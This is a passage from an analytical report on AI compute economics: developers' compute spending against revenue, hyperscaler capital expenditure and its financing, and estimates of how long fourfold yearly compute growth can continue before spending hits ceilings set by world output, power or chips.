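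OpenAI's ratio of spending to revenue has hardly changed, because both have roughly tripled. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run-rate revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The August run rate is a reasonable estimate of the whole year's revenue, since in 2025 it almost equalled the actual figure of $13.07 billion. That figure comes from financial statements that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The statements also show total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. This is consistent with a compute bill of about $16 billion, although some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things.

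The 2026 ratio is less certain than the 2025 ratio because it compares a planned budget with a single month's revenue. By either ratio, OpenAI's compute costs more than its customers pay it, and investors have to cover the difference. Smaller developers depend on investors even more. In the periods their listing documents cover, Minimax spent $3.40 on compute per dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent about $7.

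All these ratios leave out some of the computing behind the revenue. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and the developers receive part of the income. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips used for this would raise each developer's compute by roughly a quarter. Anthropic's ratio would rise from 0.58 to about 0.73, still well below one.

Anthropic has already signed contracts for much of the next year's growth. According to MarketWatch, it must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. If the trend of fourfold growth continues, its bill for those twelve months will be about $95 billion, and the contracts cover almost three-quarters of that. Anthropic could fill the gap with more short-term rental, at a higher price.

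### The industry's investment

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year, equivalent to 3% of US GDP and "almost 1%" of world output. The second figure is rounded, since dividing $1 trillion by the IMF's total for world output gives 0.79%. At the industry's pace of growth, spending would rise from 0.79% to 1% in about six months.

The hyperscalers' accounts support the estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. The same trend gives $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. At 70% annual growth, quarterly spending would have reached about $203 billion by the third quarter. Fitzgerald counted over $210 billion for that quarter from four companies, excluding Oracle, which is an annual rate of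 over $840 billion. Spending was therefore running a little ahead of the trend, unless the two counts treat leased equipment differently.

Spring forecasts were too low. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the expected 2026 total at nearly $700 billion. Axios also noted that some of the money pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems instead of new computing. Hyperscaler capex is an imperfect measure of AI capex because it includes some investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and omits everyone else's AI investment.

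A total of $1 trillion for the whole industry is also believable given how much power capacity AI companies are expected to add. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.4, and outside forecasters expected each to have five or six by the end of 2026. Adding the nearly 8 gigawatts this requires would cost about $290 billion for these two customers alone. The industry's capex each year also includes spending on sites that open later.

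AI capex is roughly nine times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about $108 billion a year based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's August run rate. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth as much as those two, so including them would hardly change the multiple.

But this multiple is falling fast. A year earlier, the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $18.5 billion. If AI capex has grown 70% since then, as the hyperscalers' capex has, it was about 32 times that revenue. The comparison also leaves out most of what the chips earn. In mid-2025, for instance, Meta was using roughly half of its AI chips to choose advertisements and posts for its users, and it counts the resulting income as advertising revenue. A data centre bought this year will also bring in rent for several years, so capex above revenue doesn't by itself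 mean a loss.

### The three starting shares

| | Level | Compared with revenue | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | about $0.5 billion | 0.7% of Anthropic's yearly rate | 0.0004% |
| Largest run if costs have stayed on trend | about $2.5 billion | 4% of Anthropic's yearly rate | 0.002% |
| One company's compute bill | $40–50 billion a year | 58% at Anthropic, about 125% at OpenAI | 0.03–0.04% |
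| AI capex | approaching $1 trillion a year | about nine times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined | 0.8% |

Capital spending on AI is about 2,000 times the cost of the largest known training run, or eleven doublings. If the cost of the largest run has stayed on trend, spending is 400 times that cost, or between eight and nine doublings.

A company's compute bill is 80 to 100 times the cost of the largest known training run, and the way OpenAI divides its compute explains most of this. Serving users took about half of its compute in 2025, which accounts for a factor of two. Final training runs took only a small share of its research compute, which accounts for a factor of ten. The difference between rental prices and amortised cost adds another factor of two, for a combined factor of 40. The remaining factor of about two arises because a developer trains several models a year and because the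 record run dates from a time when compute bills were much smaller.

AI capex is 20 to 25 times OpenAI's compute bill, partly because most of the investment is for other users. New capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic would account for less than a third of it. Capex also includes the full cost of building capacity up front, while OpenAI's bill covers only a year's rent. OpenAI paid about $16 billion in 2025 for capacity that averaged roughly 1.2 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Building a gigawatt costs $38 billion, about three years of rent at that rate. When capacity is growing several-fold a year, investment therefore stays far above rent.

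Developers could scale up their largest run by about four doublings by giving it a bigger share of their chips. Half of a $50 billion compute bill is $25 billion, which is more than 20 times the rental cost of the largest known run. But a developer would have to give up all its experiments to spend that much on one run.

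## Where could the ceiling lie?

Economic theory doesn't set a maximum share of output that AI can take, so any estimate of the ceiling is a judgement about who will keep paying and what would make them stop. The lowest plausible ceiling is the cash that the hyperscalers earn from their existing businesses, but their spending passed that level in 2026 without slowing down.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

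Operating cash flow is the cash a company collects from customers minus its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. Once it turns negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the accounts of the five hyperscalers and found operating cash flow growing 23% a year and capex growing 70%. On those trends, their combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow fit in a different quarter moved the date by about three months either way.

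The forecast held. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that capex in the first nine months of the year was $556.9 billion, more than the companies' operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Capex had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011, and a year earlier the same companies' cash flow was $143.5 billion higher than their capex. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that capex overtook cash flow in the second quarter.

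Two of the companies went negative well before their own trends implied. The quarterly figures below come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese review of the third-quarter results:

| | When capex would exceed operating cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
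| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |

A $5.2 billion EU fine and a buildup of TPUs for sale reduced Alphabet's cash flow that quarter, so the quarter may not be typical. But cash flow would have been negative even without the fine, and it was negative in the second quarter too.

To find the money, the companies cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over the nine months, according to Ehsan. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017. Before the crossing, The Decoder had reported an $85 billion share sale by Alphabet. Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, but its shares fell 7% after it reported results. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, concludes that the boom now depends on capital markets' willingness to fund it.

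If the hyperscalers had spent only their own operating cash flow, capex growth would have slowed near 0.6% of world output, to the 23% a year at which cash flow grows. With computing power per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, the computing power they buy would then grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. To spend more than their cash flow, they have to raise a sum that grows much faster than capex. If capex and operating cash flow both come to $750 billion in 2026 and keep to their trends, the shortfall is about $350 billion in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.3 trillion in 2029.

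Those sums may be too high, because Epoch AI's extrapolation leaves out any effect of AI investment on future cash flow. Sales at Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses grew 39%, 48% and 103% in the year to the third quarter, so cash flow could grow faster. But according to 王, the credit-rating agency S&P forecasts negative combined free cash flow for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029.

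### What lenders will advance

AI developers have much less cash than the hyperscalers, so their borrowing is a better test of what lenders will accept. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centres to house them.

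AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose, borrows the money for Anthropic's chips from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks are collateral in case it stops paying. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment securing it.

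The debt comes in three tranches, which are groups of loans with different places in the queue for repayment:

| Tranche | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | US Treasury yield + 1 percentage point | before B | yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | last | no |

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, provides the backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers whatever the A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $17 billion, the A investors would receive all of that plus $13 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the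 B investors would recover $2 billion.

Without Broadcom's backstop, borrowing the same amount would have cost more. At tranche B's rate, tranche A2 would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Epoch AI notes that this figure overstates the backstop's value, because A2 investors also accept a lower rate for being repaid before B investors.

How much lenders can advance depends on the payments they expect. Equal yearly payments of P for n years at an interest rate r support a debt of

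D = P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Over five years at 5.75%, D is 4.2 times P, so repaying $34.5 billion takes $8.1 billion a year. At 8.5%, it takes $8.8 billion, so the interest rate makes little difference to a debt this short. Investors' confidence that the payments will be made matters far more. The $8.1 billion was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, so investors were relying on future growth.

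Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors lent on this scale to a company with little revenue, and the lenders want to repeat the deal. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the chip financing, described the deal as the start of a platform for over 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion.

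The deal is weaker evidence about lending to AI developers themselves. Only the $4.5 billion in tranche B, 13% of the chip debt, relied on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips without a guarantee from a richer company. Google similarly backed the data-centre loans, promising to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, stopped paying rent. Even with that promise, investors charged 7.75% interest at the one site for which Epoch AI gives a rate. This kind of lending is therefore limited in large part by how much Broadcom and Google can credibly guarantee.

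A larger financing in October tested that limit. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone will fund another purchase of Broadcom's chips for Anthropic. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* relays press reports that some of the banks had considered pulling out. Broadcom's chief executive kept them in by agreeing to a higher interest rate and better protection against losses. Separately, Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City even after roughly doubling the yield. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the new Anthropic debt as bonds in early 2027, which will show whether investors still want it.

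The Bank of England is concerned about what happens if expectations change. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread to others. In one such circular arrangement, Broadcom sells the chips and guarantees much of the debt that pays for them. In its stock market filing, Anthropic also disclosed a loan of up to $42 billion from Broadcom and warned of potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose sales just as its guarantees came due.

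The Bank's estimates, summarised in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), also show how much borrowing could still grow. The hyperscalers' AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, which implies a total market of roughly $3.8 trillion. The $1 trillion shortfall projected for 2028 would equal about a quarter of that market, and the 2029 shortfall 60%. Companies can also sell shares or borrow privately, but the Bank already suspects that AI borrowing is helping to push up real interest rates worldwide.

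Epoch AI and the Bank can both be right. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments already exceed $4 trillion, more than five years of their operating cash flow. Lenders are still funding deals larger than any they funded a year ago, but that funding could stop quickly if forecasts of AI revenue fell. Lenders therefore set no fixed ceiling on capex, which could stop rising near 1% of world output if AI revenue disappoints, or go well past that with borrowed money if revenue keeps up.

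### A fixed share of output

Forecasters have often assumed a maximum share of output instead of working out who would pay. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, capped the cost of a training run at 1% of US GDP, which is now about $330 billion, or 0.26% of world output. A limit tied to one country's economy suits a government project better than a private one, because the largest AI companies sell and borrow worldwide.

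Epoch AI's 2023 model instead sets the cap as a share of world output. Epoch AI "tentatively" put that share at 0.0137% to 1.46%, with 80% confidence, but did not derive the range from past projects or company finances. The range is now equivalent to $17 billion to $1.8 trillion, a spread of 6.7 doublings.

The model draws the cap from a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the share follows a bell curve. The median is 0.14%, or about $180 billion. Cotra's limit is higher than about 63% of the values the model draws.

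These costs are amortised, meaning the model spreads a chip's price over its working life. A hundred-day run is charged only about 9% of the price of new chips, so one costing $180 billion would need about $2 trillion of hardware, or 1.6% of a year's world output. A hundred-day run at the top of Epoch AI's range would need about $21 trillion of hardware, a sixth of a year's world output. A year-long run would be charged 28% of the price, so it would reach the same cost with $6.6 trillion of hardware.

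The bottom of the range already looks too low. A run with an amortised cost of $17 billion would cost roughly $35 billion at rental prices, slightly less than Anthropic's current yearly compute spending. Anthropic couldn't devote almost all of that spending to one run today, but after another year of fourfold growth, the run would take only about a quarter of it.

### What governments have spent before

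Large state projects offer another way to judge what a country will bear. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, compare the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb with the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon. The table sets their figures beside AI capex, which is worldwide but comes mostly from US companies:

| | Peak yearly spending as a share of US GDP | In today's dollars |
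|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA during Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| AI capex, 2026 | 3% | approaching $1 trillion |

Past peaks can show that a country managed to spend a given share of its output, but not that this was the most it could have spent. They are also a poor guide to private investment, since the US government paid for both projects and didn't need them to make a profit.

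Berg and Ho estimated how large an AI training run a US government project on this scale could support. They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and computing per dollar improving 30% a year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, using 8-bit numbers to double their speed, the training run would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Replacing the 30% with the newer hardware gain of 49% raises this to about 1.4 × 10²⁹. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level would halve it.

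Their other method pooled the AI chips that US companies would own anyway, equivalent to 27 million H100s and enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on a figure between the two results: 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and some two years ahead of the trend. They assumed investment and political support, and warned that scaling up so fast leaves little time for the trial runs that usually come first. A war over Taiwan might also prompt such a project while cutting off its supply of chips.

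By late 2026, this plan's $244 billion a year no longer looks exceptional, because four hyperscalers spend that much in about three and a half months. Most of the acceleration would now come from using rival companies' chips on the same run. Berg and Ho thought this pooling alone could make the largest project four to five times bigger. The amortised cost of the $244 billion-a-year run would be about $40 billion, or 0.03% of world output, well below both Cotra's limit and the median in Epoch AI's model.

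### Power and chips

Electricity or chip production could also stop the trend while investors are still willing to pay. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
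| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chip production, and judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that other uses would take 60. The largest AI company might have a third of the remaining 30 and devote 80% of its share to one run, giving the run about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it would need.

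Since then, AI companies have added power much faster than this projection implied. Under the projection, the largest AI company would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030, but outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six each by the end of 2026. Spending more helps to ease the power constraint. Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips costs about 40% as much as the chips themselves, and thought that developers could arrange a rapid expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years. Time is the harder constraint, because spending that grows 70% a year roughly quintuples in three years.

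Delays already affect spending. Microsoft cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Anyone looking only at Microsoft's accounts could mistake the cut for less willingness to invest.

### Three ceilings for the count

The later calculations use ceilings of 1%, 5% and 10% of world output. The table shows what each would mean at the size of the 2026 economy. It assumes that about a quarter of world output goes to investment of all kinds and that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $38 billion:

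| Ceiling | Yearly spending ($ trillion) | Share of all investment | New data centres a year (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 4% | 33 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 20% | 166 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 40% | 332 |

Spending growth would halt early, at the 1% ceiling, if lenders and shareholders refused to cover a much larger gap between capex and cash flow. Companies already plan to spend close to that much. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and 王 reports an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion for 2027. If companies spend that much, they will pass the ceiling within about a year.

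Spending 5% of output would exceed the whole yearly market for highly rated company bonds, so most of the money would have to come from AI revenue or from investment that now goes elsewhere, rather than from borrowing. At 10%, AI would take two-fifths of the world's investment, and powering a single year's new data centres would take up to 332 gigawatts. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. Unless hardware costs per gigawatt rise steeply, a shortage of power stations would probably limit growth before spending reached 10%, and perhaps before it reached 5%.

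All three ceilings apply to the whole industry's yearly investment and are far too high for a single training run. A hundred-day run with an amortised cost of 1% of world output would need over $14 trillion of new hardware, more than the industry could buy in a year even under the 10% ceiling. The 0.14% median of Epoch AI's model is a more sensible limit for one run.

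## How many years of fourfold growth does that leave, and what follows?

If the industry's capex grew fast enough to quadruple compute every year, it would reach 5% of world output in about two years. At the same growth rate, the cost of a single training run would take six and a half years to reach 1%.

The count starts in late 2026 from three spending levels: $2.5 billion for the largest training run, assuming costs have stayed on trend; $50 billion for OpenAI's 2026 compute bill; and $1 trillion for AI capex. It takes world output as $128 trillion, the IMF's October figure as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), and assumes output grows 3% a year after inflation. That is close to the forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The hardware gain is either 1.49, the recent rate, or 1.3,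 the older rate.

| Starting sum | Ceiling (share of world output) | Doublings left | Years left, hardware gain 1.49 | Years left, hardware gain 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, $2.5 billion | 1% | 9.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| | 5% | 11.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| | 10% | 12.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Company's compute bill, $50 billion | 1% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| | 5% | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| | 10% | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
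| Industry capex, $1 trillion | 1% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | 5% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| | 10% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

A smaller hardware gain or faster compute growth leaves less time. If compute grew fivefold a year, the central estimate for training runs, the times in the 1.49 column would be about a fifth shorter. Starting from the largest known run, at $0.5 billion, would add 2.3 doublings and 1.7 years to the first three rows.

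The starting sum matters more than the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 10% of output adds about 2.4 years, but starting from the cost of a training run instead of capex adds more than six.

### Why a training run seems to have so much time

Training runs can grow faster than the world's AI computing power only by using a larger share of it. A run's compute equals the world's AI computing power multiplied by the developer's share of that power and the run's share of what the developer uses, and neither share can exceed 100%.

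OpenAI probably used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its share could double about three times. A run with an amortised cost of $2.5 billion costs about $5 billion at rental prices, a tenth of OpenAI's yearly bill. If OpenAI spent half its bill on the run, the run would gain another 2.3 doublings. Industry capex can double 2.7 times before it reaches 5% of world output. These add up to about eight doublings, or 5.8 years of fourfold growth, instead of the 11.3 doublings and 8.2 years in the table.

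Even the lower figure requires one company to have every AI chip in the world and to use half of that computing power on a single model. If OpenAI's share stopped at half of the world's chips, there would be one fewer doubling left.

The compute bill has the same problem. A bill of 1% of world output would be $1.28 trillion a year. At the roughly $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025, that would be enough to rent almost 100 gigawatts, equal to a fifth of average US electricity generation. Someone would first have to build the data centres, and their cost would appear in the industry's capex.

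### How much of the world's compute is left to take?

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Data-centre owners need time to install new chips, so about 16 million were probably running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier. Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three companies used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute.

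Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs may use only about half of that. Google rents chips to cloud customers, and both companies use many to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. The five largest frontier developers therefore probably have less than half of the world's total. Smaller developers, users of freely downloadable models, and people working on video, biology and robotics use much of the rest.

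The leaders could use up this room quickly. In Epoch AI's May 2026 illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, so their share passes 80% within five years.

Their share of new chips has to rise even faster:

| End of year | Share of the world's AI compute | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
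| 2025 | 20% | |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% |
| 2029 | 63% | 71% |
| 2030 | 84% | 95% |

To quadruple, the two companies must add three times what they already have, while a tripling of the world's total adds only twice the existing total. Once the two companies hold two-thirds of the total, quadrupling again would therefore take every new chip in the world. In this illustration, they reach that point in early 2030, well before their share gets to 100%.

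The date is sensitive to how fast the total grows. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks 70% growth in spending supports between twofold and threefold growth in the stock. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would hold half of it by the end of 2027 and would need every new chip in 2028. The date would also come sooner if more companies grew fourfold a year. If the five largest developers started with a combined 45% of the stock and all quadrupled their compute yearly, they would reach two-thirds by mid-2027, even with the world's total tripling each year.

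Developers can also take over chips that others already use, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's Colossus 1. But cloud companies have committed much of their existing capacity under long-term contracts, so Epoch AI expects taking over chips to be difficult and expensive.

Dean (2025) splits growth in a similar way in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with chips improving 1.35-fold and the quantity produced rising 1.65-fold. Dean also expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, which gives the leader 3.4-fold annual growth. Dean took OpenAI as the leader, with its share rising from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

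Spending has run about a year ahead of this forecast, which has AI data-centre spending reaching $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Dean's projection for chips was closer. He expected a stock equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million by then.

Dean also expects production to become a limit after 2027. AI chips have so far used only a small part of the most advanced factory lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so their production could expand by displacing other products. As there is less left to displace, Dean expects production growth to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power produced would then grow 1.7-fold a year. A leading company that held 20% of all AI computing power at the end of 2027 and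 kept growing its own 3.4-fold a year would need 95% of the new chips in 2029 and more than all of them in 2030.

Under both sets of numbers, the leaders' extra growth would end around 2028 to 2030. After that, frontier companies could grow only as fast as the industry does.

### What fourfold growth would then cost

If the industry itself had to quadruple its compute each year, capex would have to grow 2.7-fold. Epoch AI took $1 trillion in 2027 as a possible starting point:

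| Year | Capex needed for fourfold growth ($ trillion) | Share of world output | Capex growing 70% a year ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 2.7 | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| 2029 | 7.2 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 19 | 13% | 4.9 |

By 2030, AI spending would exceed half of the world's current total investment. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. With the older hardware gain of 1.3, AI spending in 2030 would be $29 trillion.

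The first step would have to be somewhat larger than the table shows. If a stock of 100 triples one year, it gains 200. To quadruple the next year, it has to grow from 300 to 1,200, a gain of 900. The industry would therefore have to install 4.5 times as much new computing power as the year before, and capex would have to triple.

Recent forecasts put capex well above $1 trillion in 2027. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the market researcher TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports that the rating agency S&P expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. S&P's research covers only six companies, all American. Starting the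 path at $1.5 trillion would bring every date forward by about five months.

TrendForce's figures imply average growth of about 82% a year over 2026 and 2027. That is faster than the 70% trend, but about half the 168% that fourfold compute growth requires. Some of the extra money pays for higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that more expensive components are raising the average price of an AI server rack.

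At 70% growth, capex takes much longer to reach the higher ceilings. World output grows about 4.6% a year in current dollars between 2026 and 2031, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Capex starting from $1 trillion in 2026 would then pass 1% of output in half a year, 5% in 3.8 years and 10% in 5.3 years. Under a 5% ceiling, the industry could therefore keep up its present pace until late 2030, and its computing power would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Fourfold growth at the frontier would end earlier, when the leading companies could no longer increase their share of the chips.

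### After reversion

Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, the computing power bought each year grows about 1.53-fold. A thousandfold increase then takes 16 years, compared with five at fourfold growth.

The hardware gain matters more after reversion than before. Reducing it from 1.49 to 1.3 takes only three months off the time until capex reaches 5% of output. But afterwards it lowers yearly growth to 1.34-fold, so a thousandfold increase takes 24 years instead of 16.

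Growth in the installed stock slows more gradually than growth in purchases, because flat capex still adds new chips each year to those already running. Suppose the stock has been tripling each year and now stands at 100, of which 67 arrived in the past year. If capex then stays flat and the hardware gain is 1.49, the same money buys 99 next year, and the stock doubles to 199. The stock grows 1.74-fold in the second year and 1.64-fold in the third, and its annual growth then approaches 1.49-fold.

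Retirements hardly change this at first, because a stock that has tripled every year contains few old chips. Chips more than five years old would provide only 0.4% of its computing power. Retirements matter more once the chips from the last boom years wear out.

Even if chips stopped improving, flat capex would add 67 a year, so the stock would grow by two-thirds in the first year. A company whose budget stops growing can therefore still train larger models for several years. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't expect a sudden "wall". It adds that companies can keep making research progress on a fixed amount of compute.

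### A slower second 2,000-fold

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives the longest of the slowdown forecasts and follows the largest training systems instead of the whole industry. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system, or 3.55-fold growth a year from 2022 to 2026.

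Nesov estimated that the Abilene training system cost $22–28 billion and that the cost of such systems was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion "borderline plausible" but thought spending would probably not reach $770 billion unless AI had become much more capable by then. If spending stopped rising after 2028, compute would grow only with price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. The compute of training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

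The $770 billion system now looks less extreme, because it would cost about half of what TrendForce expects nine companies to spend in total in 2027. But one developer would still have to finance it or persuade a cloud company to, which would be harder than spreading the same spending across the industry.

The 2050 date depends heavily on how fast compute grows after the slowdown. At 1.53-fold growth a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 18 years, until 2046. A commenter on Nesov's post reached almost the same rate, 1.56-fold, from the supply side, expecting chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold. Others pointed out that chip makers might cut their profit margins when demand weakened. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would give a one-time saving of only 2.8 of the 22 years.

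Nesov also expected the second 2,000-fold increase to improve models less than the first, because developers will run short of text. A "sparse" model, which activates only a small part of its parameters for each token, could ideally use up to 1,400 trillion tokens if trained on the 2028 system. The largest recently disclosed training sets held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text a few times with little loss, but repeating it 35 times to make up the difference would probably help much less than new text.

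AI progress may continue at the same pace for a while after compute growth slows. Another commenter expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and developers with a fixed stock of chips would learn to use those chips better.

### Longer waits between steps

Compute growth could also slow without spending reaching any ceiling, because larger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time for different levels of investment, meaning the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model:

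| One developer's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

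Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. Epoch AI also assumes that investors, who don't know whether AI will repay billions or trillions, would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next one. As projects get larger, investors have to wait longer for the result.

At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthened.

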